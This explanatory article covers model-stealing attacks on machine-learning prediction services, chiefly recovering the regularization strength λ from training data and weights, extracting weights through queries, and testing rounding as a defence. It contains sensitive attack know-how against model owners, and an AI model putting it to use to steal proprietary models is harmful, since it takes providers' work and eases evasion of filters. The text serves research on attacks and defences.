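# Stealing the hyperparameters, training algorithms and architectures of black-box models

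## What is hidden behind a prediction service, and what an attacker may already know

A black-box model is a machine-learning model that outsiders can query but not inspect. Model stealing, or model extraction, is the attempt to work out how such a model was built, or to copy its behaviour, from the outside. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022) surveys more than 100 papers on these attacks and on defences against them. The earliest dates from 2005, but most have appeared since 2016, and the large majority concern copying behaviour, where the attacker trains a substitute that gives the same answers as the original. A smaller line of research tries to recover the model's design, such as how strongly the owner penalized large weights, which optimizer did the training, how many layers the network has and what data it learned from. That work began in 2017 and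 2018 with small classifiers, and by 2026 researchers were trying to measure closed language models.

### A small model and its parts

Take a spam filter that looks at only two things in an email, the number of links and the number of exclamation marks. It computes a score

z = 1.5 × links + 0.1 × exclamation marks − 3

and turns the score into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An email with two links and ten exclamation marks gets z = 1, or a spam probability of about 73%. This is a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use, and the kind that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, trained for customers with yes-or-no problems.

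The numbers 1.5, 0.1 and −3 are the model's parameters, also called weights. Training computed them from emails that people had already labelled as spam or not spam.

The architecture is the structure into which the parameters fit. The spam filter's architecture is a single weighted sum followed by a fixed curve. A neural network has layers of units between its input and output, and each unit computes its own weighted sum and passes it through a non-linear activation function. Adding one layer of 20 units and giving the spam filter two outputs would increase its parameters from three to 102. The architecture includes the type, number and width of the layers, and the choice of activation function. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their most important width is the hidden dimension, which is the length of the vector the model computes internally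 for each token.

The training algorithm is the procedure that finds the parameters. AWS's *Learning Algorithm*, a page of product documentation, defines it as a loss function plus an optimization technique. The loss measures how far the model's predictions on the training emails are from the correct ones, and the optimizer changes the weights to reduce the loss. Amazon's optimizer was stochastic gradient descent, which goes through the examples one at a time and adjusts the weights slightly after each. Researchers use "algorithm" for either half. In *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018), it means the function to minimize, as in "logistic regression", while in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017), it means the optimizer.

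Hyperparameters are settings that a person or program chooses before or during training, such as the number of passes over the data, the size of each weight update (the learning rate), the number of examples per update (the batch size) and the penalty on large weights. Oliynyk and colleagues also count the number of layers as a hyperparameter, so the line between hyperparameters and architecture depends partly on usage. Oh and colleagues avoid the issue by using a broader term, "model attribute", for any fact about a network's architecture, optimization or training data.

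### What training minimizes, and why a good λ costs money

Many training algorithms minimize what Wang and Gong write as an objective function of the form

objective = loss + λ × regularization term

A model trained only to minimize the loss can overfit, meaning that it fits patterns in the training emails that will not recur in new ones. The regularization term counters this by penalizing large weights, and the regularization strength λ sets how heavily they are penalized. Two common versions are L1 regularization, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2 regularization, which adds up their squares.

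To see the difference, suppose the loss is (w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 0.2)², so that fit alone would give links a weight of 3 and exclamation marks a weight of 0.2. (The loss of a real logistic regression has a more complicated shape.) With λ = 1, L2 regularization halves both weights, to 1.5 and 0.1, which are the weights of the filter above. L1 regularization takes 0.5 off each weight but stops at zero, so links get 2.5 and exclamation marks drop out of the model. AWS's *Amazon Machine Learning Developer Guide* (2024) likewise says that L1 produces sparse models, that L2 produces smaller weights overall, and that an extremely large amount of regularization can push every weight to zero. The example also suggests why λ is hard to keep secret. Someone who knew the loss, and who saw a weight of 1.5 where fit alone would give 3, could work out that λ was 1. Wang and Gong built a general formula on that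 idea.

Training cannot be used to choose λ, because the optimizer would lower the objective by setting λ to zero, which removes the penalty. Owners usually choose it by K-fold cross-validation, which tests candidate values on data the model has not seen. The owner splits the training data into K equal parts, or folds, trains a model on all but one of them, and measures its performance on the fold left out. The owner repeats this until each fold has been left out once, then averages the K results to score that value of λ. After scoring every candidate this way, the owner trains a final model on all the data using the value with the best score.

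Choosing the hyperparameter λ by cross-validation, with seven candidate values and five folds, takes 35 rounds of training before the final one. λ is valuable mainly because someone who learns the chosen value can skip those 35 rounds.

### What the platforms sold and disclosed

With machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a customer uploaded data to a cloud platform, which trained a model and then used it to answer queries for a fee. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) reviewed the services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, BigML and PredictionIO. Amazon charged by the hour for training and $0.0001 for each prediction. Google and BigML also let customers sell access to their models, for at least $0.50 per thousand queries on Google's platform.

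The platforms differed considerably in what they hid. BigML let users download some models, which made those models white boxes, while Amazon and Google allowed only queries. Google did not disclose which training algorithm it used. Amazon named its algorithms but only partly documented how it transformed the inputs before training. BigML published the range, mean and standard deviation of each input feature.

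It is less clear than the research literature suggests that Amazon kept λ secret. Wang and Gong describe two ways of buying a model there. In one, the platform searches for a good λ and does not reveal it; in the other, which is cheaper, the customer supplies the value. Oliynyk and colleagues repeat this account, but Amazon's own documents differ from it. When AWS (2015) announced support for cross-validation, customers had to set it up themselves by training several models on complementary subsets of their data and averaging the results. The later developer guide gives a fixed default for L2 regularization, 0.000001, which advanced users could change, while an AWS API reference gives the default as no L2 regularization. Neither mentions a hidden search for λ. According to the guide, Amazon did set the learning rate, so there was at least one hyperparameter that customers did not control.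 The documents may not exactly match the service as it was in 2017, and AWS has since stopped accepting new users for it. Still, the secret λ is probably better treated as a feature of a type of platform than as an established fact about Amazon's.

### From full probabilities to bare text

What an outsider can infer depends heavily on how much each answer contains. AWS gives the example of a model that predicts how many stars a customer will award a product. For one customer, the model assigns probabilities of 0.9%, 27.2%, 47.8%, 17.5% and 6.6% to ratings of one to five stars, respectively. A service could return all five probabilities, only their order (three stars, then two, four, five and one), or only the most likely label, "three stars".

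At each step, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The service then picks one token, usually with some randomness, and continues from there. Some services return probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. Others return only the text, which shows the chosen tokens but not how probable the alternatives were.

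The central result of Tramèr and colleagues was that full probabilities can be enough to recover all of a model's weights, an attack called parameter extraction. For a logistic regression, anyone can convert the probability back into the score, since z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and each score gives a linear equation in the unknown weights. The spam filter has three unknowns, so three emails are enough. An empty email returns 4.7%, which means z = −3. An email with a single link returns 18.2%, or z = −1.5, so the weight for a link is 1.5. An email with a single exclamation mark gives the last weight in the same way. A model with d input features needs d + 1 queries. The yes-or-no models that the team tested took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tried. The team also trained a ten-class digit recognizer in its own account on Amazon's service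 and extracted it with 650 queries, which cost seven cents.

Withholding the probabilities makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Using labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 queries on average to match a yes-or-no model on more than 99% of inputs, and for models with several classes the number of queries rose by a factor of up to 100. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimals did not weaken the attack on multiclass regressions, and even with two decimals it did much better than an attack with labels only.

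A similar drop appears when the attacker wants to learn the model's design. Oh and colleagues trained a metamodel on thousands of other models to predict a model's attributes from its outputs, then gave it digit classifiers' outputs for 100 queries. Averaged over twelve attributes, its accuracy was 73.4% with full probabilities, 69.7% with only the ranking of the ten digits, and 39.5% with only the top label, compared with 34.9% for guessing. Surprisingly, the ranking alone contained most of the usable information.

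### Four questions for every attack

Success rates alone are a poor way to compare attacks, because an attacker who starts with the training data has a much easier job than one who starts with nothing. Four questions help to put the cases side by side:

- What does the attacker know beforehand?
- What does the attacker observe?
- What does the attack recover, and how exactly?
- What is the recovered fact worth?

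The published attacks differ most in what they assume the attacker already knows. Wang and Gong assume an attacker who has the complete training set, knows which objective function the platform minimizes, and may also have the learned parameters. This describes an ordinary MLaaS customer, who uploaded the data. Tramèr and colleagues assume no access to the training data beyond any summary statistics the service publishes. Where they were unsure how Amazon built its models, they ran the extraction under each of their guesses and kept the one whose copy agreed with the target. This works because people tend to pick hyperparameters from a short list of standard values. Oh and colleagues need a large collection of models that resemble the target at least somewhat.

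Wang and Gong's method fails if the attacker does not know the objective function, and they point out that in some cases no method could succeed. A logistic regression with one λ and a support vector machine (another way of training a classifier) with a different λ might learn identical weights from the same data. An attacker with only the data and the weights could not tell which of the two produced them.

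In the cases that follow, the attacker observes only inputs and outputs, either by sending queries or by studying material that a model has produced or received. Side-channel attacks, a separate field, rely on leaks from the machine that runs the model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists cache and memory access patterns, power consumption and electromagnetic emanations among the sources of these leaks. Side-channel attacks require physical access to the hardware or a foothold on the computer, and are not covered here.

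An attack may recover an exact number, a choice from a short list, or a guess that beats chance by some margin, and these should not be confused. A metamodel that is right half the time beats chance if the question has three equally likely answers, but not if it has two.

Papers tend to be least precise about how much the hidden information is worth. Some gains are financial, such as the 35 rounds of training saved, or the query fees that a heavy user avoids by extracting a model once and running the copy for free. Others come from using the information as a first step. A spammer who knows the filter's weights can write emails that get past it, and Oh and colleagues found that knowing a network's internals makes it easier to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misread them. They note that the same knowledge could help people protect their faces in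 photographs from automatic recognition. But a design fact can also be worthless to a particular attacker. For example, λ is useful to someone who intends to train a model again, but not to someone who only wants a copy of the spam filter. Three queries copy the filter completely without revealing λ, and the copy works just as well because predictions use only the weights.

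## Recovering the regularization strength from a trained model

The spam filter's weights and training emails together are usually enough to recover λ, though the weights alone are not. Wang and Gong showed how to calculate λ for ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty), LASSO (linear regression with an L1 penalty), logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks. The attacker is again an MLaaS customer who has the training data, knows the objective function apart from λ, and has either downloaded the learned weights or extracted them through queries.

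### Two pulls that cancel

Training ideally ends at weights where no small change lowers the objective. The slope of the objective with respect to each weight is then zero. The list of these slopes, one per weight, is the gradient. Part of it comes from the loss and part from the regularization term. Let b be the gradient of the loss at the learned weights, and a the gradient of the regularization term. At a minimum,

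b + λa = 0

The loss pulls each weight towards a better fit, the penalty pulls it towards zero, and λ is the factor that makes the two pulls cancel at a minimum of the objective. The attacker can calculate the slope of the penalty, a, from the weights alone, and the slope of the loss, b, from the weights and the training data, so λ is the only unknown. This works at any minimum, not just the lowest, because the slopes of the objective are zero at all of them, which matters for neural networks because their objectives can have many minima.

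Each weight contributes one equation, so a model with 529 weights gives 529 equations for a single number. With perfect weights, one equation would be enough. Real weights are slightly off and the equations disagree a little, so Wang and Gong use linear least squares, which picks the λ that minimizes the sum of the squared entries of b + λa. The derivative of that sum with respect to λ is 2aᵀ(b + λa), where aᵀb means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate

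λ̂ = −(aᵀa)⁻¹aᵀb

With only one λ to find, aᵀa is a single number, so the formula is a division. Each model weight with nonzero aⱼ gives an estimate of λ, −bⱼ/aⱼ, and the formula averages these estimates in proportion to aⱼ². Large model weights therefore count for more than small ones under an L2 penalty, while all nonzero ones count equally under an L1 penalty.

It is easy to prove that the estimate is exact when the weights are an exact minimum. At that point b = −λa, where λ is the true value, so

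λ̂ = −(aᵀa)⁻¹aᵀ(−λa) = λ(aᵀa)⁻¹aᵀa = λ

The proof requires at least one nonzero entry in a, which in practice means at least one nonzero weight. It also requires the objective to have a gradient at the minimum, which some algorithms' objectives do not have.

*Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019), a survey, describes the attack as getting many linear equations "through many queries". This is misleading because the equations come from the weights, so an attacker who already has the weights doesn't need to send any queries.

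### A ridge regression with two weights

Suppose the training data consists of three examples, with inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) and labels 1, 2 and 2. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With λ = 1, ridge regression minimizes

(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 2)² + (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + w₁² + w₂²

Setting both slopes to zero and dividing by two gives 3w₁ + w₂ = 3 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 4, so the learned weights are 0.625 and 1.125. (Without the penalty they would be about 0.67 and 1.67.)

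Now take the attacker's side, with the three examples and the two weights but not λ. The model's predictions are 0.625, 1.125 and 1.75, which miss the labels by −0.375, −0.875 and −0.25. The gradient of a squared loss is twice the sum of each error times its input. The gradient of the L2 penalty is twice the weights. The twos cancel, so the attacker can leave them out and use a = w and

b = −0.375 × (1,0) − 0.875 × (0,1) − 0.25 × (1,1) = (−0.625, −1.125)

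This is exactly −w, so λ̂ = 1. Either weight would have given the same answer without the other.

The result depends on having all the training data. If the attacker lacked the third example, b would be (−0.375, −0.875). The first weight would imply a λ of 0.6 and the second a λ of 0.78, and the formula would return 0.74. The attacker could tell from the mismatch between the two weights' estimates that something was wrong.

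### Other losses and other penalties

For other algorithms, only a and b change. In the table below, pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i and w·xᵢ is its score. Labels are 0 or 1 for logistic regression and −1 or +1 for support vector machines.

| Algorithm | b, from the loss | a, from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ | 2w |
| LASSO | 2Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ | sign(w), nonzero weights only |
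| Logistic regression, L2 | Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ | 2w |
| Logistic regression, L1 | Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ | sign(w), nonzero weights only |
| Support vector machine, hinge loss | −Σyᵢxᵢ, over examples with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) < 1 | 2w |
| Support vector machine, squared hinge loss | −2Σyᵢ(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ))xᵢ, over the same examples | 2w |

For the spam filter, the entry of b for links is the sum, over all training emails, of the error in the email's predicted probability times the number of links in the email.

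With an L1 penalty, the slope of |w| is −1 for negative weights and +1 for positive ones, but there is no single slope at zero. Wang and Gong therefore drop the equations for zero weights and use the rest. For example, training LASSO on the three examples above with λ = 5 gives weights of 0 and 0.75. The slope of the loss for the second weight is −5, which gives λ̂ = 5. The slope for the first weight is −4.5. According to the optimality conditions in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011), the slope of the loss for a zero weight is at most λ in absolute value, so the discarded equation still gives a lower bound of 4.5 on λ.

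If λ is large enough, every weight is zero and only that kind of lower bound remains. Kim, Koh and colleagues (2007) explain in *An Interior-Point Method for Large-Scale ℓ1-Regularized Least Squares* that an L1 penalty makes all the weights zero at a finite λ, while an L2 penalty only brings them closer to zero as λ grows without limit. Wang and Gong put the threshold for LASSO at λmax = ‖Xy‖∞, the largest absolute entry of the product of inputs and labels, but the correct value for the objective they write is twice that. In the example, Xy = (3, 4), so their formula gives a threshold of 4, but λ = 5 still leaves a nonzero weight, and the weights all reach zero only at λ = 8. The error doesn't harm the attack, which works over a wider range of λ than they state.

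### Support vector machines

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), also has a kink on the margin, where y(w·x) is exactly 1 and the loss has no single slope. The loss is zero for examples on the correct side and beyond the margin, where y(w·x) is above 1, and it increases linearly as y(w·x) falls below 1. Wang and Gong again leave out the examples at the kink, and estimate λ from those with y(w·x) below 1.

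Leaving out a training example removes a term from every equation, whereas leaving out a zero weight in LASSO removes one equation and does not affect the others. Hastie, Rosset and colleagues give the full conditions for a minimum in *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*. In these conditions, each example on the margin contributes with a multiplier between 0 and 1. Ignoring these contributions biases the estimate. For a support vector machine without a constant term, the form Wang and Gong write down, the estimate falls short of the true λ by the sum of the missing multipliers divided by 2‖w‖². The exactness theorem therefore does not hold for the regular hinge loss when examples on the margin have nonzero multipliers.

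A model with one weight and two training examples shows how wrong the estimate can be. The inputs are 1 and −1, with labels +1 and −1, and the objective is 2 × max(0, 1 − w) + λw². If λ is 2, the weight is 0.5, both examples fall short of the margin, and the formula correctly returns 2. If λ is 0.5, the weight is 1 and both examples lie exactly on the margin. The attacker then has no examples to use, so b is zero and the formula returns 0 instead of 0.5.

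Wang and Gong nonetheless report accurate estimates for all the support vector machines they tested, so the missing terms were presumably small on their datasets. The squared hinge loss does not have this problem because its slope shrinks smoothly to zero at the margin.

### Kernels, two penalties and neural networks

Kernel methods let a linear algorithm learn curved relationships. A kernel function measures the similarity of two inputs. To make a prediction for a new input, the model multiplies each training example's similarity to that input by a learned coefficient αᵢ and adds up the results. The attacker works with these coefficients instead of the weights and gets one equation per training example.

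For kernel ridge regression, let K be the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples. The objective is ‖y − Kα‖² + λαᵀKα, and its gradient is 2K(Kα − y + λα). If K is invertible, setting the gradient to zero leaves

y − Kα = λα

For every training example, the label minus the prediction equals λ times the coefficient, so a single example with a nonzero coefficient is enough to find λ. The same relation holds in ordinary ridge regression. The labels of the three examples above exceeded the predictions by 0.375, 0.875 and 0.25, and since λ was 1, these are also the coefficients. The sum 0.375 × (1,0) + 0.875 × (0,1) + 0.25 × (1,1) gives back the weights 0.625 and 1.125.

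A kernel usually has a hyperparameter of its own. Wang and Gong used a Gaussian kernel, whose width σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and fixed σ at 10. Their attacker has to know σ to calculate K, and therefore to recover λ. That is a substantial assumption, because the best λ can depend heavily on σ, and someone who had only λ would still need the σ that goes with it. When Hastie and colleagues trained support vector machines at four kernel widths, the narrowest kernel did best with the most regularization and the widest with the least.

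Elastic Net is linear regression with both penalties, λ₁ for L1 and λ₂ for L2. The list a becomes a table A with two columns, sign(w) and 2w, and the same least-squares formula returns both values. Take the three training examples again, with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. The weights are 0.5 and 1, the slopes of the loss are −2 and −3, and the attacker has

λ₁ + λ₂ = 2
λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 3

which gives 1 and 1. The method needs at least two nonzero weights of different sizes. If both weights had been 0.5, the two equations would have been identical, and the attacker would have learned only the sum of λ₁ and λ₂.

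The neural networks in the paper have one hidden layer. Wang and Gong use only the weights from the hidden layer to the output, which gives one equation per hidden unit. Let hᵢ be the list of hidden-layer values for example i, and ŷᵢ the prediction. For a network trained on squared error, half the gradient of the loss is Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢ. The paper has the opposite sign, yᵢ − ŷᵢ, so the formula as printed would give −λ. Its formula for classification networks is correct. The reported experiments recovered positive values of λ, so the error is probably in the write-up, not the code.

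### How accurately it worked

Wang and Gong tested the method on six datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Regression | 442 | 10 |
| GeoOrig | Regression | 1,059 | 68 |
| UJIIndoor | Regression | 19,937 | 529 |
| Iris | Classification | 100 | 4 |
| Madelon | Classification | 4,400 | 500 |
| Bank | Classification | 45,210 | 16 |

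They trained each algorithm with seven values of λ, spaced by factors of ten from 0.001 to 1,000, using the open-source library scikit-learn. They then calculated λ̂ from the data and the weights and measured the relative error, |λ̂ − λ|/λ. They ran all of this on a laptop. For the regression algorithms, the relative error was below 10⁻⁴. The paper describes the estimates for the other algorithms as accurate too, across the whole range of λ. For L1 penalties, they only tested λ up to the point where the weights became zero.

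Ridge regression and kernel ridge regression gave the smallest errors. Wang and Gong attribute this to their analytical solutions, which make the learned weights exact minima. In the two-weight example, training comes down to solving two linear equations. scikit-learn's *Ridge* documentation lists two direct solvers that are unaffected by the tolerance setting because they do not work by successive approximation. Kim and colleagues note that LASSO has no analytic formula. The library's standard LASSO solver adjusts one weight at a time and, according to scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, stops once it is provably within a set tolerance of the minimum. But the same page describes another LASSO solver that yields the exact solution, so LASSO's extra error seems to come more from the choice of solver than from LASSO itself.

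The theorem guarantees the right answer at an exact minimum, so these tests mostly measure how close scikit-learn's solvers get to one. They are good evidence that ordinary training gets close enough for the attack to work. They are weaker evidence about commercial platforms, because the attacker in the tests had the exact data, the exact objective and unrounded weights.

An attacker needs to know the exact objective, including its constants. Wang and Gong write the LASSO loss as a sum of squared errors, while scikit-learn divides that sum by twice the number of examples. On the Diabetes data, a regularization strength of 1 in scikit-learn therefore corresponds to a λ of 884 in the paper's notation. An attacker who confused the two conventions would be wrong by a factor of 884, and the equations would not reveal the error because they would still be consistent with one another.

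### Weights with more than one explanation

An attacker who has to guess the objective function can sometimes tell from the equations that the guess was wrong. Suppose the attacker has the ridge weights 0.625 and 1.125 but assumes LASSO produced them. The slopes of the loss at these weights are −1.25 and −2.25, so LASSO would require λ = 1.25 for the first weight and λ = 2.25 for the second. No single λ fits both, which rules LASSO out.

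Researchers studied the general problem of inferring an objective from an optimal choice before anyone applied it to stealing hyperparameters. In *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011), Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd estimate, among other things, how much consumers value products from what they buy at different prices. They treat large leftover errors as a sign that the assumed model is wrong. However, many objectives can be consistent with the same choices, and a constant objective is consistent with any choice. They therefore recommend fixing a known part of the objective in advance, as Wang and Gong do by assuming the loss function.

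Small leftover errors, however, don't prove that the guess was right. If the three inputs from the ridge example stay the same but all the labels are changed to 2, ridge regression with λ = 1 learns the weights (1, 1), and so does LASSO with λ = 2. Both sets of equations hold exactly, so an attacker with the data and the weights can't tell which algorithm was used. The example illustrates Wang and Gong's point about logistic regression and support vector machines.

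The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to retrain on other data. With the original labels of 1, 2 and 2, ridge regression with λ = 1 gives weights of 0.625 and 1.125, while LASSO with λ = 2 gives about 0.33 and 1.33.

Sometimes λ is ambiguous even when the attacker knows the algorithm. In the support vector machine with two training examples, every λ above 0 and up to 1 produces the weight 1. Hastie and colleagues describe the general case, in which a support vector machine that can separate the two classes completely settles on the separator with the widest margin once λ is small enough. Lowering λ further changes nothing, so at best an attacker could find an upper limit on λ.

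The model may have been trained without a penalty. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that adding random noise to a network's inputs during training has the same effect as adding a regularization term. In linear regression, independent noise with variance σ² on each feature adds σ²‖w‖² to the expected squared error of each example, so with n examples it acts like an L2 penalty with λ = nσ². If the owner of the ridge model had used no penalty but a large number of noisy copies of the three examples, with noise variance 1/3, the weights would have been almost the same. The attacker would have reported λ = 1 even though the owner never set a λ, but that value would still work for retraining on the same data.

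The attacker needs the training data as much as the objective, and needs it in the form that the algorithm received. A platform that rescales or otherwise transforms the inputs before training, as Amazon's did, changes b. If the data is unknown, the zero-gradient condition can be used to search for it instead. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) starts from the known weights of a network trained with weight decay, a form of L2 penalty, and searches for training examples that would make the gradient zero. The unknowns are then whole inputs and their coefficients, which can't be found by a simple division.

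The attack cannot recover many other hyperparameters because they do not appear in the objective. Wang and Gong list the learning rate, the batch size, the dropout rate (the share of units that training randomly switches off at each step) and the number of trees in a random forest among the settings they leave to future work. For ridge regression, no method can recover the learning rate from the final weights if training converges, because the objective has only one minimum and every learning rate that reaches it produces the same weights.

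## What happens when the parameters are inexact or rounded

An attacker rarely has weights that exactly minimize the objective. The solver may have stopped early, the attacker may have extracted the weights through queries, or the provider may have rounded them before sharing. A second theorem by Wang and Gong gives the size of the resulting error in λ̂.

### How errors in the weights carry over to λ

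Let w* be the minimum closest to the attacker's weights, and Δw the difference between the two. With the training data fixed, λ̂ depends only on the weights, so a Taylor expansion around w* gives

λ̂(w* + Δw) = λ̂(w*) + Δwᵀ∇λ̂(w*) + ½Δwᵀ∇²λ̂(w*)Δw + …

The gradient ∇λ̂ lists how fast the estimate changes with each weight. At an exact minimum the formula returns the true λ, so λ̂(w*) = λ and

λ̂ − λ = Δwᵀ∇λ̂(w*) + O(‖Δw‖²)

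For small errors the last term is negligible, and halving the error in the weights halves the error in λ̂.

For ridge regression, the gradient is exactly −Xy/‖w*‖², where Xy is the product of inputs and labels. In the example with two weights, Xy is (3, 4) and ‖w*‖² is 1.656. Rounding the weights from (0.625, 1.125) to (0.6, 1.1) lowers each by 0.025, so the linear term gives an error of 7 × 0.025/1.656, or 0.106. The formula for λ̂ returns 1.108 instead of 1, an actual error of 0.108, so the remainder is less than 0.003.

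The effect on λ̂ depends on the direction of the parameter error as well as its size. Raising the first weight by 0.04 and lowering the second by 0.03 changes the weights more than the rounding did, but the two linear effects cancel and λ̂ is 0.997.

Wang and Gong checked the theorem on the Diabetes data. They trained a ridge regression with λ = 1, changed one weight by various amounts Δw and computed the estimate λ̂ each time. The error in λ̂ was proportional to Δw for very small changes and grew quadratically for larger ones. This agrees with the theorem, but the result was almost guaranteed because λ̂ is a smooth function of the ridge weights.

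For support vector machines with the plain hinge loss, the estimate of λ does not always change smoothly with the weights. In the earlier example with one weight and λ = 0.5, the weight is 1 and both training examples lie exactly on the margin. If the attacker's value for the weight is 0.999, both examples fall short of the margin and the estimate is 1.001, but if it is 1.001, neither does and the estimate is 0. The theorem does not cover such cases, and more accurate weights would not help.

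### Solvers that stop early

An exact solution can take a lot of computation, so the owner of a large ridge regression may use an approximate one. A solver that starts from zero and stops early tends to leave the weights too small, as a larger penalty would. If both weights in the ridge example were 1% too small, the attacker would estimate λ at 1.04.

Like training on noisy inputs, early stopping can produce an estimate of λ for a model that had no penalty. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same zero-gradient equation to study implicit regularization, the ways a training procedure favours simple solutions without an explicit penalty. They trained an unpenalized linear regression on 1,000 synthetic examples and fitted a ridge penalty to the weights at various points between the first and thousandth steps. The fitted λ was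 positive at first and shrank towards zero during training, closely matching the theory of early stopping.

### Weights extracted through queries

When a platform does not share the weights, the attacker can first extract them with the equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues and then apply the formula for λ̂. Wang and Gong tested this combination with regression algorithms on the Diabetes data and classification algorithms on the Iris data. They still recovered λ accurately because the extracted weights were very accurate, and they report similar results on their other datasets.

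That accuracy depends on how precisely the service reports its probabilities. The spam filter returns 4.7% for an empty email and 18.2% for an email with one link. These rounded figures give a weight of 1.507 for links instead of 1.5. This error affects λ̂ in the same way as any other Δw. If the service returned only labels, the errors in the extracted weights would generally be larger.

Extracting the weights of a neural network takes far more queries than extracting those of a logistic regression. Oliynyk and colleagues describe attacks on networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. These attacks search for inputs at which a unit switches on or off, because those points reveal the unit's weights up to their sign. One such attack took about 312 queries per parameter on a network with 210 parameters, or roughly 65,000 queries in total.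 A logistic regression with 209 features also has 210 parameters, but extracting them takes only 210 queries.

In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged, so an attacker cannot learn the original scale of the weights from queries. The penalty depends on that scale, so an attacker who wants λ would have to determine the scale in some other way before using the formula.

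### Rounding as a defence

If inexact weights lead to inexact estimates, a provider could round the weights on purpose. To test this, Wang and Gong split each dataset in half for training and testing and chose λ by five-fold cross-validation. They then rounded the learned weights to between one and five decimals and tried to recover λ. Even rounding to one decimal changed test performance by less than 2% for every algorithm.

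On the Diabetes data, rounding to one decimal increased the relative error in λ̂ by a factor of about 10¹¹ for ridge regression and about 10² for LASSO. LASSO's error stayed below about 10⁻³ on all the datasets, so rounding hardly protected it. The factor for ridge is less impressive than it looks, because the error without rounding was close to zero. If that error had been 10⁻¹², a factor of 10¹¹ would bring it to 10%. Wang and Gong count rounding as effective whenever the error increases, which is a weak standard.

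Rounding protects the hyperparameter λ more under an L2 penalty than under an L1 penalty. The attacker gets an estimate of λ from each weight, −bⱼ/aⱼ. With an L1 penalty, aⱼ is −1 or +1, and rounding doesn't change it unless the weight becomes zero. With an L2 penalty, aⱼ is proportional to the weight, so rounding changes aⱼ too, and dividing by a small aⱼ magnifies any error in bⱼ. The denominator in the gradient of λ̂ is the sum of the squared weights for ridge regression and the number of nonzero weights for LASSO. The sum is much smaller than the number when most weights are well below 1 in magnitude.

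Wang and Gong make the same argument about the denominators, although their approximation of the ridge gradient treats the denominator as constant. In the two-weight example, this approximation would predict an error of 0.053, half the real one. The comparison between penalties still holds, but it depends on the weights being small. LASSO with λ = 2 learns weights of 0.33 and 1.33 from the same three examples. Rounded to one decimal, these weights give an estimate of 2.2 for λ, with about the same relative error as the ridge estimate.

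The loss function matters too. On the Madelon data, rounding to one decimal increased the error by these factors, all with L2 penalties:

| Loss | Increase in relative error |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (logistic regression) | 10⁵ |
| Squared hinge | 10⁶ |
| Plain hinge | 10² |

The likely reason is that the slope of the plain hinge loss does not depend on how far an example falls short of the margin. Rounding therefore changes b only if an example crosses the margin. Otherwise, only a is slightly wrong. If no examples lie on or cross the margin, the relative error in λ̂ is at most ‖Δw‖/‖w‖, so a 1% error in the weights causes at most a 1% error in λ̂. With cross-entropy or the squared hinge loss, a change in the weights alters the contributions of many examples to b at once, and these changes can add up.

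Whether a 10% error protects λ depends on how the owner chose it. If the candidate values were spaced by factors of ten, as in Wang and Gong's first experiments, an attacker who got 1.108 would conclude that λ was 1. Small values are harder to recover. With λ = 0.001, the ridge example's weights round to 0.7 and 1.7, and the formula returns −0.07, which is impossible. The attacker could tell that λ was small, but λ = 0.01 produces the same rounded weights. However, the unrounded weights for the two values differ by less than 0.01, so picking the wrong one would make almost no difference to someone retraining on this data.

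A provider that rounds the weights customers download would also have to answer queries with the rounded weights. If it answered them with the original model at full precision, customers could extract the unrounded weights of a linear model with a few queries. Even when the provider rounds, the estimate of λ can remain good enough to make training cheaper.

### Deep networks

Wang and Gong did not test networks with more than one hidden layer. The closest thing to a later test is work by Rudoler and colleagues, who were not studying attacks. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 200 units under 36 combinations of L1 and L2 penalties, then estimated the strength of each penalty from the weights and the data. The estimates were quite accurate for intermediate penalties but unreliable for very weak and very strong ones. Very weak penalties contributed little to the gradient, while very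 strong ones pushed many weights so close to zero that the smoothed L1 penalty used in these experiments became indistinguishable from an L2 penalty.

Apparently no one has published an attack that recovers λ from a large network in this way. *ImpMIA* uses a related condition, but to infer which examples were in the training data. *(A)iSpy* (2026) obtained hyperparameters from language models with up to seven billion parameters, but it used a trojan in the training infrastructure instead of solving for them.

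One obstacle is that large networks may never reach a minimum. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that the gradient did not go to zero for an image classifier and a language model, even after the training loss had levelled off. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) found mixed results. The gradient shrank during training on a small image dataset and for the language model BERT, hardly fell for GPT-2, and grew on the large image dataset ImageNet. A nonzero loss gradient would not defeat the attack if a penalty balanced it exactly, but the theorem does not help when the weights are still far from any minimum.

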